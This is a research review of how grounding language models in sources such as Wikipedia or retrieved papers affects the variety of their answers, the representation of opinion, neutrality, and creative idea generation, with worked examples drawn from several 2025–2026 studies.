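Hu and colleagues built a system called DIVERGE for this purpose. After each answer, the model lists the viewpoints it has covered and proposes a new one. The system then searches for evidence on that viewpoint, favouring documents unlike those already used, and the model writes the next answer from them. Ten answers cost 17.5 cents on average with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, compared with 7.4 cents for ordinary retrieval.

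A user can also ask for ten different answers at once. When Qwen3-235B had no source, this raised its share of distinct claims to 87.6%, but a judge model's quality rating fell from 4.3 to 3.3 out of 5. DIVERGE's answers kept a rating of 4.5.

### Whose knowledge the answers contain

In Wright and colleagues' study, retrieval helped topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China more than those from the other countries. The more varied the web pages on a country's topics were, the more retrieval helped (a correlation of 0.73). The researchers searched from the United States, so they may have missed pages that a local user would find.

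They also compared what the models wrote from memory with Wikipedia articles in English and in each country's own language. For five of eight countries, the models' claims covered significantly more of the variety in the English articles than in the local-language ones. For the other three there was no clear difference. The models were answering in English, so some bias towards English sources is unsurprising. Retrieving from the English Wikipedia would probably strengthen this bias, but a local edition may have much less to retrieve.

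### What this means for a single encyclopedia

Wright and colleagues retrieved web search results, so their finding doesn't directly apply to a system that uses only an encyclopedia. Web pages on a topic may have different authors who chose different facts and disagree with each other, while Wikipedia usually has one main article that its editors have worked into a single account.

An encyclopedia can still widen an individual answer. WikiChat's replies contained more claims than GPT-4's, and Wikipedia's list of physicists has many more names than the models produced on their own. These studies did not test whether grounding in Wikipedia raises or lowers the variety across many users' answers. A system that gives everyone the opening of the same article could well lower it.

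The long-term worry is knowledge collapse, in which the range of knowledge people can reach shrinks over time as they rely on models for information. Wright and colleagues' diversity scores mostly rose across successive models, so they don't show a collapse under way. But Wright and colleagues warn that retrieval may stop helping if model-written text fills the sources. Druck and Smith's count of machine-written pages among ChatGPT's sources suggests that such text has begun to fill them.

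Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested a related process in two small models, OPT-125m and GPT-2. They trained the models on Wikipedia text, then retrained them for ten rounds on text that the models had written. In some runs, they divided the text among two, four or 16 copies of a model and pooled the output after each round.

A single model was best at predicting the original text in the first few rounds but then deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, a group of four did best on average. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in each round also slowed the decline. These experiments involved retraining, not retrieval, and the models were tiny. The results support keeping several independently trained models and a supply of human writing, but they don't show how fast a collapse would happen in practice.

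### Facts and opinions

Variety matters most when people disagree. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, argue that retrieval handles opinion badly because developers have built it for questions with one right answer. They contrast asking what the corporate tax rate in the United States is with asking what small business owners think of current tax policy.

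Uncertainty about the tax rate comes from ignorance, so it should shrink as evidence accumulates. Uncertainty about what an owner thinks comes partly from real differences between owners. If 55% of them oppose the policy, interviewing more owners will make that figure more precise, but it won't bring it closer to 100%. In the researchers' notation, θ is the thing in question and D the collection of documents. As D grows,

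- for a fact, P(θ | D) concentrates on the one true value
- for an opinion, P(θ | D) approaches the distribution of opinion in the population.

A system that treats disagreement as an error will therefore be wrong about the second kind of question. Agrawal and colleagues surveyed 36 datasets for testing retrieval systems and found only one that tested how well a system combines opinions. Two others partly tested whether a search finds different perspectives.

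Common methods for varying search results don't solve the problem, because they avoid choosing passages that resemble each other. Two posts with opposite opinions of the same fee may use nearly the same words, so these methods may drop one.

Agrawal and colleagues built a system in which a language model labels documents before the search program indexes them. The labels record what each opinion is about, how positive or negative it is, and some facts about its author. The researchers tested the system on posts by online sellers and on hotel reviews. They used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the mix of opinion in the retrieved documents was from the mix in the whole collection. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 60% of the posts in the collection score −20 and 40% score +20, but the retrieved posts split 90% to 10%.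 Matching the collection means moving 30% of the retrieved posts by 40 points, so the distance is 0.3 × 40 = 12.

The labels reduced this distance from 8.9 to 7.2 for the sellers' posts and by 24% to 48% for the three hotels. Five of the researchers' colleagues at Amazon compared 48 pairs of answers about the sellers' posts without knowing which system had written them, and preferred the new system's answers 79% of the time. The test was small, and the researchers had picked subjects that people disagreed about.

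A model might be able to write a balanced answer without retrieved text, but it can't include a view that it neither learned in training nor received in its input. Retrieved text also influences the answer. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, found that four models' answers to 210 disputed questions leaned the same way as the documents supplied to the models.

### Neutrality in an encyclopedia

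Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy requires editors to represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published, as *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) explains. Each view gets space in proportion to its prominence in those sources, which the policy calls "due weight". An article about the Earth therefore gives no prominence to the belief that it is flat, although that belief can have its own article. On a live controversy, editors should describe the dispute without settling it or looking for a middle position.

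Agrawal and colleagues also respond to the objection that their approach could amplify fringe views by saying that a system should represent opinions in proportion to how common they are. In practice, their system measures how common an opinion is in its collection of documents. It therefore weights views by counting documents, as Wikipedia does, but it counts whatever people posted rather than reliable publications.

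There is a strong case for Wikipedia's choice, because the popularity of a belief is poor evidence that it is true on a question of fact. If half the members of a forum believe that a vaccine causes an illness, but large studies have found no link, an answer that gives both sides equal space misleads the reader. Many public disputes mix facts with values, so a system can't simply send factual questions to one source and questions of opinion to another.

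Counting posts doesn't reliably measure public opinion either. People with a complaint may post more often than satisfied customers, and one person can post a hundred times. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a collection may be a biased sample of the population. A reader who doubts the balance of a Wikipedia article can look up its sources and challenge the editors. The rule also allows editors to include popular opinion by citing a published survey. "In a 2025 survey, 55% of owners opposed the policy" is a factual claim that a system can check, even though it is about opinions.

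Some evidence also supports the rule. Johnson and colleagues, most of whom work for the Wikimedia Foundation, cite research that found that bias on American political topics fell steadily during the English Wikipedia's first ten years.

Its main weakness is that published views don't represent the whole population. A group that rarely publishes, or whose language has few newspapers and journals, may get little space even if many people share its view. Johnson and colleagues note that some language communities have far fewer sources than others, and that editions interpret and enforce the policy differently. Only 126 of the more than 300 editions have a formal version of it. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) describes a test about disputed territories. Its designers expected Wikipedia's articles to be similarly neutral in every language, but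 they still labelled each document's content because volunteers write the editions independently.

Wikipedia's rule therefore suits a user who wants to know the main positions on a dispute and how much support each has among experts. It doesn't suit someone who asks what guests think of a hotel, because few reliable publications cover that. To answer that question, a system needs reviews or a survey.

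Even a perfectly balanced article can produce a one-sided answer, because due weight applies to the article as a whole and a retrieval system usually supplies only parts of it. Suppose an article has 12 passages, nine about the majority view and three about a minority view. If the system picked three passages at random, the chance that it would miss the minority view completely is

(9 ÷ 12) × (8 ÷ 11) × (7 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.38

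or 38%. Search programs don't pick at random, so the result also depends on the question. Someone who asks why people oppose a policy may get only the passages by its critics. Supplying the whole article avoids this if the model can read that much text. Checking the answer claim by claim won't reveal the problem, since a one-sided answer can have a factual precision of 100%.

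## What does grounding do to inventive ideas?

Grounding a model in an encyclopedia might stop it from inventing facts but also make it less inventive. Someone who asks for new uses for a teapot wants ideas that nobody has had yet, so no encyclopedia can contain them. A one-sided answer about a policy is different because it leaves out views that people already hold, which an encyclopedia could contain.

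### The case for a trade-off

Mohsin and colleagues argue that creativity and factual accuracy are "fundamentally at odds" in language models, because original ideas and invented facts both come from picking unlikely words.

Their main example is temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. The model gives each possible next token v a score z_v, and the program turns the scores into probabilities at temperature T:

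p(v) = e^(z_v ÷ T) ÷ Σ_w e^(z_w ÷ T)

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 0.5, their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, they are about 51%, 31% and 19%. The higher temperature produces unusual uses more often if the tokens begin three uses for a brick, and wrong dates more often if they are three dates for a treaty and the right one has the highest score. A model can't reliably distinguish the two cases, so any fixed temperature reduces either variety or accuracy to some extent.

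Mohsin and colleagues also set out a more radical argument, that improvisation requires hallucination. A model could avoid inventing facts by writing only what its training text supports, but then it would never write anything new. To improvise, it has to go beyond that text, and some of what it then writes will be false.

They express the trade-off as

A + αC = κ

where A is accuracy, C is creativity, α is the weight given to creativity and κ is the model's total capacity. If α is 0.5, raising creativity by 0.2 lowers accuracy by 0.1. Mohsin and colleagues therefore recommend retrieval, strict checking and a low temperature where accuracy matters most, and a high temperature with looser checks for creative work.

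The equation is an assumption. It treats κ as fixed, although a model with a source can use information beyond its own weights. If the source raised κ by 0.1 in this example, creativity could rise by 0.2 with no loss of accuracy.

Temperature also affects creativity less than the argument requires. In *How Context Injection Shapes Creativity in LLM-Generated Alternative Uses*, Wong, Goes and colleagues cite research that found only a weak correlation between the two. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) found that raising the temperature did not make GPT-4o's ideas as varied as people's.

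The argument about improvisation doesn't separate new claims from new proposals. The proposal "Your city could lend umbrellas at bus stops" may go beyond anything in the training text, but it isn't false.

### Stricter rules about facts

CREATE, a benchmark by Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), seems to show the trade-off directly. A model has to list as many connections as it can find between two things, such as the racing driver Sebastian Vettel and someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. One answer is that Vettel drove for Scuderia Toro Rosso, as did Max Verstappen, Piquet's partner. The researchers built 931 such questions from Wikidata.

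The score, called creative utility, rewards connections that are both strong and different from each other:

score = Σ γ^(i−1) × q_i × d_i

Here q_i is the rating of the i-th connection, from 1 to 5, based on its weakest link. Having the same stepfather rates higher than having the same nationality, because far fewer people share a stepfather. The distance d_i runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the connection differs from the most similar one already counted. A γ below 1 gives later connections less weight. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a model finds three connections rated 5, 4 and 4. If the second is completely different from the first (distance 1) but the third nearly repeats the second (distance 0.1), the score is 5 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 4 × 0.1, or about 8.9.

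Normally a connection counts only if every link in it is true. Wadhwa and colleagues also tried looser rules, which accepted a connection if the share of true links was above a cutoff. Scores fell as they raised the cutoff. Under the strictest rule, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, and the open models scored far lower.

However, the fall follows from the method. The models had already written their answers, so a stricter cutoff could only remove connections. The fall can't show whether a model would produce fewer connections if it had to be accurate.

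The fact-checker, the open model gpt-oss-120b, also removed many true links. One researcher checked a sample of the rejected links by hand and found that about half were true. For example, the model rejected a link between the musicians Rick McPhail and Thees Uhlmann because it had no information about a musician called McPhail. Obscure true links like this score well on the test, so removing false links might lower scores much less if the checker had a good source.

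Gemini 3.1 Pro provides better evidence of a trade-off. It scored lowest among the leading models, partly because it left out connections that might be false. It was working from memory, though. A model that could look up a doubtful connection would have less reason to leave it out.

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, changed how models produced their answers instead of filtering them afterwards. They expected methods that reduce hallucination to reduce creativity as well. They tested three on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters:

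- With retrieval, the model received three passages from a collection of programming tutorials, documentation and code.
- With chain-of-verification, the model drafted an answer, wrote questions to test it, answered them and revised the draft.
- With layer-contrast decoding, a program adjusted the model's predictions. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and the program subtracted an early layer's predictions from a later layer's, which favours tokens that gain support late in the process.

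One task was to solve 199 programming problems while avoiding a growing list of banned techniques. The originality score was the share of techniques in a program that appeared in none of about 30 human solutions to the same problem. A program with five techniques, one of them new, would score 20%. The other task was to write stories that met up to 39 constraints, and the score measured how rarely the stories repeated short sequences of words.

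| Change in score | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-verification | −3% to +12.5% | +2% to +8% |
| Layer-contrast decoding | −2.5% to +3% | −8% to −2% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | Not tested |

These are relative changes, so a 5% fall would take a score from 20% to 19%. Chain-of-verification raised the score for most models, and layer-contrast decoding lowered it slightly for most. Retrieval raised or lowered the score slightly, except in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where it never raised the score.

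The opposite effects suggest that whether originality falls depends on the method. Banerjee and colleagues found that early layers best predicted creative output, and layer-contrast decoding subtracts the output of one of these layers. When they strengthened the layers most linked to creativity and weakened those least linked to it, solutions became more original and no less correct. They think chain-of-verification helps because questioning a draft leads the model to consider alternatives, although writing a second draft might help regardless of the questions.

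The result for retrieval is weak evidence about grounding. The programming problems were written as short stories, while the collection was mostly technical, so the retrieved passages often lacked the insight needed to solve a problem. Better-matched passages might have shown the model unfamiliar techniques or drawn it towards standard ones. The originality score also counted new techniques in programs that didn't work, and neither task measured false statements about the world.

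### Facts close to the problem and far from it

Wong and colleagues tested how the subject of the added facts affects ideas. They used the Alternative Uses Test, a standard test of divergent thinking (producing many different ideas for one open task). Four open models (Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.1 and two from the Qwen family) each gave 20 uses for bamboo, chopsticks, a fork, a shoe, soap and a teapot.

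In the basic version, the model received no facts. In four others, it was told to use a short factual text by GPT-5, which it received before each answer. Depending on the version, the texts were about the object itself, closely related things, unrelated things or random things. The researchers used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to find the related and unrelated words. In a sixth version, the model received no facts but gave several candidate answers at a time with a probability for each. This made 2,880 answers, which the same four models rated from 1 to 100.

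| Facts supplied | Creativity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 69.0 |
| None, several candidates at a time | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| About the object | 85.9 | 80.8 |
| About related things | 86.0 | 81.6 |
| About unrelated things | 83.0 | 81.1 |
| About random things | 88.1 | 85.4 |

Facts about the object gave the highest scores for value, 82.3 compared with 71.9 without facts, and facts about related things came close at 81.5. Only facts about unrelated things significantly increased the number of categories that each set of 20 answers covered, from 9.4 to 12.4.

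Every kind of fact raised both creativity and novelty scores, so accuracy and creativity don't always trade off. The answers for the fork drew on the texts supplied. After a text about Friesian horses, a model suggested using a fork to tease tangles out of the long hair on their legs, though it said a comb would be better. After a text about the virginal, an early keyboard instrument, it suggested plucking the strings with a fork. A text about forks led to a suggestion to carve meat, which the text gave as the purpose of early two-tined forks. A text about pitchforks led to an answer about fighting with a pitchfork, which isn't a use for a table fork.

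The new element in an idea often comes straight from the supplied text, and it can make the idea unusual without making it good. The models that wrote such answers also judged them, with no human judges, so they may have overrated them. The category count groups answers by the words they share, so texts about 20 different subjects can raise it just by bringing in different vocabulary.

The wording of the instructions may also have helped, because the researchers asked for "a new answer" when they supplied facts but only "an answer" in the basic version. The difference between unrelated and random facts is also hard to interpret. A randomly chosen word will usually have little to do with a fork, so the difference may partly reflect which words happened to be chosen.

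An earlier experiment with people gave a different result for novelty. Wang and Nickerson (2019), in *A Wikipedia-based Method to Support Creative Idea Generation*, used links in a concept's Wikipedia article to find closely related concepts, then repeated this to reach more distant ones. Related concepts helped people produce more ideas, and the ideas were more useful. Remotely related concepts tended to make ideas more novel, but unrelated ones did not.

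In both experiments, related material made ideas more useful. The results for novelty differed, perhaps because people and models respond differently to unrelated material. A person who sees "virginal" while thinking about forks may find no connection and ignore the word, while a model told to use the text will always produce a connection. Wang and Nickerson used concepts from Wikipedia as stimuli but did not require people's ideas to stick to what the articles said, which would be a much tighter form of grounding.

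Ordinary retrieval searches for text similar to the request, so it mostly finds closely related material. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* that this can keep ideas close to well-known work. In their example, someone wants language models to reason more reliably on unfamiliar tasks. A similarity search finds papers on reasoning in language models, and the resulting idea combines those methods. A search that follows links between concepts finds work on cause and effect, which leads to a less obvious proposal.

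### One source or several

The effect of a source also depends on how many ideas come from it. Examples can restrict people's ideas, an effect psychologists call fixation. Deng and colleagues cite research in which product developers who saw existing products had fewer and less novel ideas. In another study, people borrowed from examples even after the researchers told them not to.

Something similar should happen in a language model, because each token it writes depends on the text before it, including any source and its own earlier ideas. Deng and colleagues asked GPT-4o for fitness products one at a time. In their example, if an early idea is a smart device that tracks progress, many later ideas may also combine sensors with tracking.

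They therefore distinguish the variety of ideas within one session from the variety between sessions. People's ideas differ because each person knows different things, but separate sessions with one model all start from the same weights, so they tend to return to the same ideas.

*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of variety in a much larger experiment. Ten open models wrote 45,000 research ideas on 15 machine learning topics. For each topic, each model wrote 50 ideas with no papers and 50 with each of five methods of choosing papers. For each method, the model received ten different sets of eight papers and wrote five ideas from each set. It saw only the papers' titles and abstracts.

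The five methods chose papers in different ways:

1. papers similar to the topic
2. relevant papers with the most citations
3. a mixture based on similarity, shared concepts and papers that other papers cite together
4. one central paper and the papers it cites
5. chains of papers that cite each other over time.

For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues used four models from 2025 and papers from 2026, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. They turned each idea into a vector and measured the average distance between the vectors. Ideas generated from the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas generated without papers, depending on the method. When they pooled the ideas from all ten sets, the first four methods gave 10.2% to 18.1% more variety than using no papers, and the chains gave about the same variety as using no papers. The sets of papers in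 the chains were more alike than those from any other method, which probably explains why pooling helped less.

The model often relies on very few papers, which may be why a single set narrows its ideas. Wang and colleagues removed one paper at a time and measured how much the model's token probabilities changed for each part of an existing idea (its motivation, central idea, approach and test plan). In 79.3% of ideas, the most influential papers for the four parts came from just one or two of the eight papers, including 39.5% in which a single paper had the most influence on all four. Groups of ideas were more varied when their most influential papers varied more (a correlation of 0.70), though this doesn't prove causation.

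The order of the papers also matters. The first paper shown had 21.7% to 34.5% of the total influence, even when the researchers shuffled the papers. An equal share would be 12.5%.

The benefit of adding papers is less certain in newer models. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2026 models from the same four families. On average across the five methods, adding papers increased the variety of pooled ideas by 0.015 in the 2025 models but reduced it by 0.015 in the 2026 models, mainly because the newer models produced more varied ideas without papers. A single set of papers still narrowed the 2026 models' ideas when the researchers switched on step-by-step reasoning.

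Three commercial models still benefited from different sets of papers. With papers chosen for similarity to the topic, their variety scores were:

| | No papers | Ideas from one set | Ideas from all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.273 | 0.230 | 0.328 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.314 | 0.261 | 0.400 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.347 | 0.278 | 0.364 |

The most-cited papers and the central-paper method gave similar gains, but the mixture lowered variety in all three models. None of the three is its maker's strongest model, so the size of the effect in the leading models of late 2026 is unknown.

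All these ideas were about machine learning, and the sources were research abstracts. A system that supplies the same encyclopedia article every time resembles the case with one fixed set of sources. Linked articles could provide the variety of several sets, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### One good idea or a varied set

A person who needs one good product may need a different form of grounding from a company that wants a hundred different proposals. In the main comparison, giving the model papers barely changed the average quality of individual ideas, which scored 5.83 out of 10 without papers and 5.72 to 5.91 with them. Papers made the ideas slightly more significant but less feasible. The effects also depended on the subject. In reinforcement learning, all five methods increased variety and lowered quality, while in applications to science and cognition they reduced variety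 and raised quality.

Chains may make ideas more novel without making them more varied. Shahhosseini and colleagues report a test in which Chain of Ideas, the system that inspired the chain method, scored 3.21 for novelty, compared with 2.44 for a model without it. A system that arranged ideas in a graph scored 3.83. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, however, chains produced a less varied pool of ideas than the other four methods. Each idea may look new next to existing work while all of them develop the same few lines of research. The comparison between the two studies is only suggestive, because Chain of Ideas includes steps that Wang and colleagues left out.

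*Creativity-RAG* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for product designers that uses Wikipedia to help produce a single idea. The system is a customised version of ChatGPT running GPT-5. Given a product to design, it takes a list of parts and functions from Wikipedia. For each item, it finds a related product among 300 winners of the Red Dot design award. It then combines features of those products into a new design. Its instructions allow only features from the award winners.

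For a portable blender, the system proposed a self-cleaning jar, a swappable blade unit, a base that can charge a phone, and a magnetic cap that must be closed before the motor will run. GPT-5 on its own proposed a bottle-shaped blender with a ring of lights and a magnetic charging port, small enough for a car's cup holder. Han and colleagues judged the system's design more novel, useful and feasible.

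This is one example, and the people who built the system compared the designs themselves. One of the award winners was already a self-cleaning portable blender, so that feature wasn't new. Each feature works in an existing product, but that doesn't prove they would work together. The example does show that a rule about sources can apply to the parts of an idea without requiring any source to contain the whole idea.

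### How much depends on the judge

The experiments' results differ partly because they measure creativity in different ways, and none of the measures is very reliable. Wang and colleagues had three doctoral students rate 20 ideas and compared their average ratings with those of the AI judges. The correlation was 0.68 for novelty relative to the papers supplied but only 0.31 for quality. For novelty relative to all published research, the students barely agreed with each other (average correlation 0.14). CREATE's score correlated at 0.55 with the average creativity ratings of two of the researchers.

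Measuring the distance between vectors requires no judge but can confuse wording with meaning. Deng and colleagues compared two people's suggestions to eat more fruit, one of which also mentioned vegetables. The suggestions had a similarity of only 0.37 because their wording differed. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both proposed by a model, had a similarity of 0.71 because their descriptions mentioned the same sensors and apps.

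This problem could affect the finding that using different sets of papers widens the range of ideas. Each set has its own technical terms, which can make the vectors differ even when the proposals are similar. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ideas with different wording may share the same scientific approach. They found the same pattern when they compared titles, central ideas and other parts separately, but they used vectors for those comparisons too. Having human experts count the distinct approaches would be more convincing.

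### Designing a system for ideas

The clearest lesson for developers is to change the source between batches of ideas. Writing more ideas from the same eight papers did not produce as much variety as using different papers. The DIVERGE system does something similar for disputed questions by searching for a new viewpoint before each answer. With an encyclopedia, a program could follow links outwards from the main article, as Wang and Nickerson did, and give each session an article at a different distance. Closer articles should make the ideas more useful, and more distant ones should make them more novel. Changing the order of the passages would also stop the same one from always coming first.

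A second step can reduce repetition within a session. Deng and colleagues had the model write short titles, revise them to make them more different, and only then expand them into full ideas. They also gave each session the background of a different ordinary person. The backgrounds made sessions differ more from each other but increased fixation within each one, while revising the titles reduced it. With both methods, the model's ideas were more varied than people's. A source may affect a session much as a background does, so combining varied sources with title revision makes sense, although Deng and colleagues did not test that.

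Asking a model for citations while it is still writing may make its ideas less varied. When Wang and colleagues did this, ideas from the same papers became about 10% more alike, though the difference could be due to chance. A developer can avoid the risk by letting the model finish its ideas before looking for evidence.

The checker should test only an idea's factual claims. A proposal to lend umbrellas at bus stops, for example, can stay even if it is based on an Oslo scheme that never existed.

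Some proposals depend on factual premises. If a model writes, "Bamboo holds water without swelling, so this bottle needs no lining," and the encyclopedia contradicts the first half, the system should return the whole idea for revision. If the encyclopedia doesn't cover that claim, WikiChat's rule of deleting every unsupported claim would be too strict for brainstorming. The system could keep the idea and mark the premise as unverified, so a designer knows to test the bamboo before making the bottle.
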